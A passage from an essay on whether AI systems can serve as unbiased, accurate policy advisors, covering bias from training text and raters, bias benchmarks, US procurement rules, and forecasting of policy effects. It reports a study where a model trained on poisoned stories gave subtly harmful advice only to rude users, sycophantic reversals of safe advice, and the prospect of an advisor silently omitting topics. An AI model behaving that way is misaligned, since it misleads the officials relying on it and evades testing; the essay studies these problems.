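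How much a government should spend on preventing damage in 2126 depends heavily on how much future people count, so a shift like this could greatly affect an AI advisor's recommendations. The experiment didn't test policy advice, though, and thousands of stories on one theme are a far stronger influence than a model would get from ordinary text.

The result also means that bias in training text is harder to correct. These sets of stories differed only in who held which view, so a developer who tried to balance the training text by counting the arguments on each side of an issue could not have told them apart.

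Human raters influence a model more directly. They compare its answers, and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. If most raters think a carbon tax is obviously sensible, they will tend to prefer answers that assume it is. A developer could detect this by asking raters about their politics and comparing the scores each group gives. It could then recruit raters from all sides, or give each side's ratings equal weight.

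Raters disagree even when they have written criteria. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), human graders who judged pairs of political answers agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Two AI graders from rival companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. The AI graders were more consistent than the human graders but not necessarily fairer, since models trained on similar text could share the same biases.

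### Preferences that nobody intended

A model can also acquire preferences that nobody stated in its training text. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, characters in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets but never said whether they enjoyed it. Only the narration hinted at their feelings, for instance by describing a character's fingers pausing over the keyboard. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Kimi-K2.6 on these stories and then made it choose between spreadsheet tasks and comforting people. Before this training, it chose spreadsheets 36% of the time. That rose to 66% after stories in which characters seemed to like spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which weren't in the stories.

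A taste for spreadsheets is harmless, but a preference about whose lives matter would not be. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences of that kind by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, over and over. They then tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no such scale. Real choices are also a little erratic, so the researchers gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

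P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x pulls ahead.

The scale fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also used it to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and found that GPT-4o valued lives unequally by nationality. An advisor with that preference would fail the standard of counting everyone's interests equally, and its users might never notice. As a possible correction, the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

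It is less clear how much forced choices reveal about the advice a model would give. The ethics experiment with the university sweatshirts tested the same models with open questions and with forced choices between fictional charities, some helping future people and some helping present people. GPT-4.1 favoured the future-focused charity 16% of the time, but 69% of the time after the control stories, in which the universities were random. Its answers to the open questions had hardly changed. A government that wanted to know whether its advisor leaned towards future people would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests. It would do better to collect many realistic recommendations from the advisor and work out how much weight they gave each group.

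### The developer's instructions and interests

Developers also shape a model's politics on purpose. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained versions of its model Claude to have traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. It also uses a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. In the version it described in November 2025, Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. The company found that the system prompt could make a substantial difference.

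Instructions that suit the public may not suit a government. Another of the traits Anthropic wants Claude to have is the belief that it isn't its place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That seems reasonable with a stranger who wants to talk about immigration, but a minister who wrongly believes that a neighbouring country's carbon tax raised emissions needs an advisor that will correct her. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay accurate, so Claude would have to decide which instruction mattered more.

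System prompts are the easiest of these influences to inspect. A company can publish its prompt, as Anthropic does, and a buyer can compare the model's answers with and without it. Businesses that build products on Claude can replace Anthropic's instructions with their own, but the effects of training are harder to remove.

A developer's commercial interests could bias a model's advice through training or instructions, or through the developer's choice of which problems to leave unfixed. To test for this, an official could ask how strictly to regulate OpenAI, then ask the same question about Google and about an invented company with the same products and market share. If the model recommends more lenient regulation whenever the company is its own developer, the official has found a conflict of interest. This test would miss a model that favoured the whole AI industry, because it would give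 the same lenient answer for every company. To detect that, the official could compare the model's advice on AI companies with its advice on drug makers or banks that pose similar risks.

### The user's own views

Sycophancy comes partly from human raters, because models trained on their preferences learn to agree with people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five leading AI assistants it tested. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

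It can abandon good advice for the same reason. In one part of *Story Imprinting*, an AI playing the user asked the model for everyday advice on subjects such as medicine and home safety, then insulted it halfway through the conversation. Even the original Kimi-K2.6, before the researchers fine-tuned it, sometimes reversed its earlier safe advice. It apparently took the insult as a rejection of the advice, and the researchers regard this as sycophancy rather than malice. An AI policy advisor could face similar treatment from an angry minister.

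OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures a political version of this fault. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral version asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while one of the charged versions says that the country is being invaded. An AI grader then scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, on five faults:

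- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little or no bias in its models when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when it was charged. Amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common faults. Strongly charged liberal questions increased bias the most, more than charged conservative ones did. The worst-case bias scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

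OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all answers, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. A policy advisor would get almost only such questions, so its rate could be higher.

Governments could reduce sycophancy by hiding from the advisor what the minister hopes to hear. A civil servant could rewrite each question in neutral terms and remove the minister's name and party. For important decisions, the office could ask the question again from the opposite point of view and check whether the factual claims change. This takes little effort with software, whereas a human economist would soon guess what was going on.

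### Asking from both sides

The most detailed published test of even-handedness uses pairs of requests, such as one to defend Democratic health policy and one to defend Republican health policy. In 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, giving low marks if, for example, one side got three careful paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

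| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four models roughly equal. It also counted how often each model mentioned opposing views, and these rates varied much more. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned them in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Llama 4 refused the most requests, at 9%.

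The comparison was uneven because Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct its own models to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still came first. Each test conversation was one short request and one answer, and most were about American politics, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a month of discussion with Brazil's finance ministry, for example. Developers have since released newer models.

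The companies also design and grade their own bias tests. Anthropic trained and tested Claude against its own definition of even-handedness, and used a Claude model to grade the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, as the grader, and checked its grades against reference answers that OpenAI had written. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", so the company had a commercial reason to look neutral.

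As precautions, Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. The two graders' overall scores were strongly correlated (0.86 for even-handedness). They disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A model's score can therefore depend on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as equal treatment.

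A model can treat both sides equally and still get the facts wrong. If it invented one study in favour of a carbon tax and one against, it could still get full marks for even-handedness. And if the evidence strongly favours one side, an honest advisor will write a stronger case for that side and lose marks on a test that rewards equally strong cases. A paired test therefore needs a separate check of every factual claim, against evidence that neither the developer nor the parties selected.

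OpenAI's test also left out web search, because a separate system finds and selects the sources. This is a serious omission for a policy advisor, which would spend much of its time reading reports. If it kept finding reports from one think tank, it could summarize each one fairly and still mislead the minister.

A bias may also appear only under particular conditions. The researchers behind *Story Imprinting* trained a model on 6,000 stories, in 100 of which a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model later gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user was rude, and never when the user was polite. Anyone who tested it only with polite questions would have passed it. (Models that deliberately hide their aims from testers are a harder problem.)

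Surveys avoid AI graders by asking people to judge the answers. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. The finding is more persuasive because Democrats perceived the slant too, though they had no obvious partisan reason to complain. Many of the models could also give more neutral answers when instructed to, and more users trusted those answers. But people in a survey judge how an answer sounds, so they may perceive a slant in an accurate answer that happens to favour the left.

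### Advice on war and diplomacy

Tests of political bias compare parties within a country, but an advisor to a foreign ministry could favor some countries over others or recommend force too readily. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested seven models for both problems using 400 scenarios written by experts (Jensen et al., 2025, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*). Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

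If a model gives different advice to different countries in otherwise similar circumstances, its users should want to know why. The gap between Qwen and Claude shows that a ministry's choice of supplier could affect how aggressive its advice is. It doesn't show which model was biased, because restraint can be a mistake and there is no agreed correct level of escalation to measure against.

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain why better tests are hard to build. A real crisis has no fixed list of moves, so multiple-choice scenarios leave out much of what diplomats do. Governments conceal their intentions and sometimes lie about them, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The people involved also disagree about what counts as success, since a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own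 political survival at once. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining success is partly a political act.

They also screened 79,954 records of academic work from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 relevant papers. This is partly because governments don't want to reveal how they use AI in diplomacy, and suppliers have contracts that discourage them from discussing failures. Allied governments may buy the same model, so one bias could affect all of them in the same crisis.

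Pozniak and Sania would test a model on small, well-defined tasks and leave people to combine the results, rather than ask whether the model is good at foreign policy. For example, a ministry could check whether the model summarizes a treaty correctly without agreeing on what the country should want from it. They would also give systems credit for pointing out trade-offs and preserving uncertainty. This would catch many factual errors, but the people combining the results could still introduce their own biases.

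### When the buyer defines neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

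The order justifies this with examples. One model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. Another said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The White House argued that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. There is a good case for some rule of this kind. The refusal to produce the images is the kind of unequal treatment that a paired test would detect, and a government that set no standard would be accepting whatever its supplier chose.

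But the buyer then decides what counts as ideology. The order's example of an ideological dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause that the president's party opposes. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump, at the signing, invited companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". A later administration could keep the wording and treat different views as dogma.

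*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the implementing memorandum, focuses more on documentation. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, the results of paired political tests, and details of any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and can terminate a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It encourages but doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems, so some models that advise on war may not be held to them.

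Agencies have since applied the principles differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made them a mandatory contract clause in May 2026, with bias testing before use and monitoring afterwards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, softened its requirements. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the GSA's draft. The final version drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), published in October. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, but the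 government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The order remains in force, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that a Pentagon memo of 20 October called compliance mandatory and supplied sample contract language.

Critics of the GSA clause welcomed the changes but thought the remaining wording too vague. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, favoured testing for bias but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could call any content they disliked ideological and refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, said an administration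 with a political agenda could also interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly.

Suppliers have reason to take such a risk seriously, because losing the government's business is expensive. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reports that early in 2026, amid a dispute over restrictions on military use of Claude, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using it. The dispute wasn't about neutrality, but it showed how far a government buyer could go against a supplier that resisted its demands. A supplier worried about losing government contracts might soften its model's answers on a disputed subject before anyone asked it to.

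To detect this, outsiders would need to compare the government's version of a model with the public version on the same questions. To prevent it, a legislature could require agencies to publish their tests and the answers that failed, and could give the job of defining bias to a body on which the opposition has an equal say. The US rules provide for considerable disclosure, but mostly from the supplier to the agency.

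### Would a more capable advisor be less biased?

Greater capability would probably help most where bias consists of factual error. A better model could notice that ten articles about a carbon tax all rely on the same flawed study, or that its sources come mostly from one side. If developers trained it to forecast events accurately, as Shulman proposes, false beliefs about politics would lower its score, and training would tend to remove them. This works only for beliefs that events can contradict, so it would not correct a model that gave future generations too much weight, since that would not make its forecasts less accurate.

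Evidence from current models doesn't suggest that bias disappears on its own. When Anthropic reran its test with Claude reasoning at length before answering, even-handedness did not improve significantly. OpenAI's newer models scored better than its older ones, but the company had been working to reduce political bias in the meantime, so the improvement may have little to do with capability.

Sycophancy could get worse as models become more capable, because a more capable model would be better at guessing what a minister wants to hear and at finding respectable arguments for it. The model will use this extra ability to please people if training rewards that, but if training rewards accuracy, it could use the ability to tell the minister something unwelcome in a way she will accept.

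Unintended preferences are unlikely to fade as models grow. *Utility Engineering* found them more consistent in larger models, which at least makes them easier to measure. A consistent preference for one country's citizens would slant every recommendation in the same direction, while the effects of an erratic one would partly cancel out over many decisions.

Greater capability would not remove a slant that a developer or a government had asked for, and it could make the slant harder to detect. When a less capable model has to avoid a subject, it tends to refuse or change the topic, which a minister will notice. A superintelligent model could write a fluent, accurate report that seemed complete and never led her to think of the subject.

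## How well AI can forecast what a policy will cause

An AI system can predict events accurately and still mislead a minister about what her policy would do. Shulman's case for AI advisors depends on training them to forecast, and by late 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human ones on questions about what would happen in the next few months. But a minister choosing a policy wants to know what difference it would make. There is less evidence on how well AI can predict that, and the evidence is less favorable.

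### Three forecasts about one scheme

Suppose a government may adopt a job-subsidy scheme next year, and people want to know whether unemployment will rise. An unconditional forecast gives the probability that it will rise, without assuming whether the government adopts the scheme. A conditional forecast gives the probability that it will rise given that the government adopts the scheme. A causal forecast, like the earlier one for the carbon tax, estimates how much the scheme itself would change the probability. If X is the adoption of the scheme and Y is a rise in unemployment, statisticians write the first two as P(Y) and P(Y | X). For the third, they compare P(Y | do(X)) with P(Y | do(not X)), where "do" means that somebody determines whether X happens, rather than just learning whether it did.

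The last two can point in opposite directions. Say there is a 30% chance of a recession, and the government adopts the scheme in 80% of recessions but only 20% of other times. The scheme works. It cuts the chance of rising unemployment from 60% to 50% in a recession, and from 20% to 10% otherwise. Over a thousand such years, the numbers come out like this:

| | Recession years | Other years | Years in which unemployment rises |
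|---|---|---|---|
| With the scheme | 240 | 140 | 120 + 14 = 134 of 380 (35%) |
| Without it | 60 | 560 | 36 + 112 = 148 of 620 (24%) |

The conditional forecasts are therefore 35% with the scheme and 24% without it, and both are correct. The scheme lowers the risk of rising unemployment by ten percentage points whether or not there is a recession, but a minister who mistook the gap between the forecasts for the scheme's effect would conclude that it destroys jobs. The forecast is higher with the scheme because most of the years with it are recession years. Unemployment would rise in 220 of the thousand years (22%) if the government always adopted the scheme, and in 320 (32%) if it never did.

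The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, doesn't detect this mistake. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that didn't would score (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

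Over the 380 years with the scheme, an advisor that always says 35% gets an average score of about 0.23, where lower is better, while one that gives the causal figure of 22% gets about 0.25. A developer who trained an AI on what happened after governments acted would therefore reward the 35% forecast. That forecast correctly answers the conditional question, and a capable system might well be able to give both figures, but its score wouldn't show whether it can. Nobody can score the causal forecast directly, because each year happens only once, with the scheme or without it.

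Current AI models can give forecasts that are easily mistaken for estimates of a policy's effect. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports Claude Opus 5's forecast of the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. The forecast was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Its explanation was that such a law was very unlikely (1.5%), and that a Congress which passed one would almost certainly be reacting to some shock. These numbers are quite sensible as conditional forecasts, but a legislator who read only the two numbers would think that a pause made disaster about eight times as likely.

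### The record on ordinary questions

Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, are the usual standard for judging AI forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found them well ahead of the language models of the time. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still cited guesses about when AI would catch up as far apart as Tyler Cowen's one to two years and Nate Silver's 10 to 15.

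Cowen's guess looks better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

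Half the questions in ForecastBench come from prediction sites, where people bet or vote on events, and half from databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Every system submits its probabilities before the outcome exists, so it can't have read the answers. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since. To compare them, the Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. On those from prediction sites, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 such questions and the market scored 0.100, so they beat the market by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on a different, later set of questions.

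"Parity" here means that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google systems, the figure was about 15%. The Institute notes that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and that the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

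The newest results also mostly concern events a few weeks away, because a new system joins ForecastBench's provisional leaderboard about ten days after it submits its forecasts and the main leaderboard after 50 days. ForecastBench includes longer-range questions, but many have yet to resolve.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts and so has a financial interest, disputed the finding within weeks. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 volunteers worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams, which produces better forecasts. It also objects that some questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, have little relevance to governments. Some superforecasters had made similar complaints before the result. When the Institute surveyed them for a report in February 2026, their median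 guess was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them added that this wouldn't mean much, and that one said some systems would eventually pass by luck if enough entered every fortnight.

The complaint about ForecastBench that matters most for policy is that models can copy market prices. On questions from prediction sites, it gives them the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw, so the model probably added little judgment of its own. Dominus calculated how a model would score by copying the prices. The scores below use ForecastBench's index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

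| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were given. None did significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the prices don't make the comparison unfair. But they limit what a government can learn from it, because nobody runs a betting market on a newly drafted subsidy scheme, and the basic models were close to guessing without a price. The more elaborate systems may do much better without one, but their developers don't publish enough detail to tell. AI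 had already drawn level with superforecasters in May on the database questions, which have no market price, so copying prices can't explain all of its performance.

A live competition had similar results. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a seasonal cup in which hundreds of people and AI systems predict the same events over four months. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. This contest avoids the frozen-baseline problem because everyone forecasts the same questions in the same season, but the human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

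Metaculus also compares its ten paid professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their latest lead at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

Together, these results strongly suggest that AI forecasts events a few weeks or months away about as well as very good human forecasters do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says language models are close to competing with them on social and political questions, though a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't. He has been working with an AI forecasting company. A minister who wants to know whether unemployment will rise by spring can get a cheap and credible forecast from AI. Nobody has had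 time to run the same test on forecasts that look several years ahead.

### When growth breaks

Most of these contests use yes-or-no questions, which limit the penalty for a bad mistake. If the question is whether an epidemic will pass 10,000 cases by June, a forecaster who is sure it will, and is wrong, gets the same penalty whether he expected 12,000 cases or 12 million, even though a health minister would order far more hospital beds for the larger number.

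Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for ranges instead. For each series of numbers, a model gave five values, including one it thought the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The 1,339 series were weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. Each showed the first 12 weeks of a season, as cases began to climb. More capable models gave better ranges at two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of +0.64 between a model's general ability and the quality of its forecasts. At 20 weeks they gave worse ranges, and the correlation was −0.41. They had detected the growth and raised their upper estimates as if it would continue, but by then the epidemic had peaked.

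The same thing happened with COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash (36 months ahead) and hyperinflation (up to 48 months ahead). To check the cause, the researchers generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, and other series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the straight lines, so the problem comes from fast growth followed by a drop, not from the drop alone.

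In these tests the models mostly saw bare numbers and had little room to reason. Telling them what the numbers measured fixed the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stabilize them but still kept "following the trend". Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

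This is a serious weakness in a policy advisor, because governments often act to break a trend. A minister deciding on a lockdown needs a realistic forecast of cases without one. If that forecast is a hundred times too high, almost any measure will seem to have worked very well. She couldn't detect this weakness from a model's scores on yes-or-no questions. In a similar test on a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did worse on long-term forecasts when scored on the ranges they gave, but better when scored on yes-or-no answers. The Institute said in July that it would add range questions to ForecastBench in the autumn.

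### From conditional to causal

Conditional forecasts are hard to test because they can be scored only if the condition is met. If a government rejects a subsidy scheme, for example, nobody can check a forecast that the scheme had a 35% chance of causing a particular effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test in about 2025, according to a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had talked to people there. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the models didn't fully understand what a conditional was. The Institute's staff expected AI to improve gradually. They thought it was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, wouldn't guess whether it beat an average smart person, and hoped to have a better measurement within a few months. This account is second-hand, has no figures, and describes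 models that companies have since replaced, so I would treat it only as a warning that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones.

The staff also described a way to build a causal forecast out of conditional ones. The forecaster lists the background conditions that affect both the decision and the outcome, makes a forecast within each, and then averages them according to how likely each condition is:

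P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z),

where z runs over the conditions. In the subsidy example there are two, recession and no recession, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 22% with the scheme. The same sum without it gives 32%. Ten yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but only a modest expense for an AI. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

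Choosing the conditions is the hard part. If the finance ministry adopts the scheme because it has private information about factory closures, and the closures aren't on the list, the forecast will wrongly attribute them to the scheme. Including everything doesn't solve the problem. A list that included "firms hired more subsidized workers" would hold fixed what the scheme is supposed to change, and make the scheme look useless. So a forecaster needs a fairly good idea of what causes what before the formula is any help.

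FutureSearch takes a more informal approach. It tells its AI to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, including how other people would react. FutureSearch thinks this works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Those conditions fit a charity choosing which grants to make, but they fit a parliament poorly, because it has hundreds of deciders and can repeal next year what it passed this year. The company admits that it has no general method, and the track record it offers is for its ordinary forecasts, not for forecasts of what each option would lead to.

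### Predicting experiments

Randomized experiments can test an AI's causal forecasts. If a labour ministry offers a subsidy to 500 of 1,000 jobseekers, chosen at random, a recession would affect both groups alike, so any difference in employment beyond chance is due to the subsidy. An AI can predict that difference before the results are out, and its prediction can then be compared with the measured one.

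In *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in 70 American survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was just as high for unpublished studies that the model could not have read about. This was an impressive result for a 2023 model, but a correlation shows only that larger predicted effects went with larger real ones. An AI that predicted every effect at twice its real size would have a perfect correlation of 1, yet a ministry relying on its forecasts could fund a scheme that cost more than it was worth.

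Later work suggests that models exaggerate effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had models simulate the participants in published psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced most of the main findings, but with larger effects than the human participants showed, and they often produced an effect where the original researchers had found none.

Economics experiments are closer to what a finance minister needs. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses the plans that economists file before they run a study to test models on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. All the results came out after the models' training text ended. It finds considerable scope for such forecasts to inform policy. More capable models seemed to do better, though fewer studies were recent enough to test them on. It recommends using the forecasts to inform priors, the estimates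 people start from before they have evidence. This use is sensible and much more modest than replacing experiments with forecasts.

Even an AI that perfectly predicted the results of experiments could not forecast all of a policy's effects from them. Survey experiments typically record people's answers shortly after they read something, while a minister wants to know who will have a job in two years. A trial with 500 jobseekers is also too small to affect wages across the country, as a national scheme might.

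### Simulated populations

Some researchers use AI models to simulate the public. They give a model a description of a person, such as a 68-year-old retired miner who votes conservative and heats his house with coal, and ask it to answer questions as he would. They repeat this for thousands of invented people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) proposed using models this way in *Out of One, Many*. The method would appeal to governments because they could test a policy such as a carbon tax on a simulated national population overnight.

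Several studies advise against trusting models to imitate people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn that models standing in for human participants can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) urge caution about using models as substitutes for people at all. The title of a 2026 paper, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, states the main problem for policy. A simulated coal town could match the real one in age, income, voting and current opinion of the tax, and still react quite differently once the bills went up. The match would show only that the model can describe the town as it is now, while the minister needs to know how people there would change.

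### Replaying history in a game

Freeciv is an open-source strategy game, modelled on the Civilization series, in which several nations build cities, trade, make alliances and fight. To see the effect of a decision, a researcher can save a game, play on from that point with and without the decision, changing nothing else, and compare the results.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), released by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, is a first benchmark of this kind. Models read a report on turn 60 of a game in which computer-controlled players run every nation, then forecast the game's state 30 to 210 turns later. Even ordinary forecasts became poor at long range. The average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

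The benchmark has only two small causal tests so far, both described as demonstrations. One changed a nation's government to a republic, and the other gave the nation 500 gold. All nine models forecast more accurately when told about the change, so they had some idea of its effects. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's score worsened from 0.169 on the original game to 0.360 on the republic version. A fictitious condition that changed nothing in the game left its score almost unchanged, so the word "if" didn't cause the worse score.

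Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. They made eleven kinds of change, to things like a nation's treasury, its cities or its attitude to its neighbours, and also made trivial changes as placebos. They scored a model's estimates of the effects as

1 − (sum of the errors) / (sum of the true effects),

ignoring plus and minus signs in both sums. If a change raises a nation's output by 10 and the model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts no effect scores 0.

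| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

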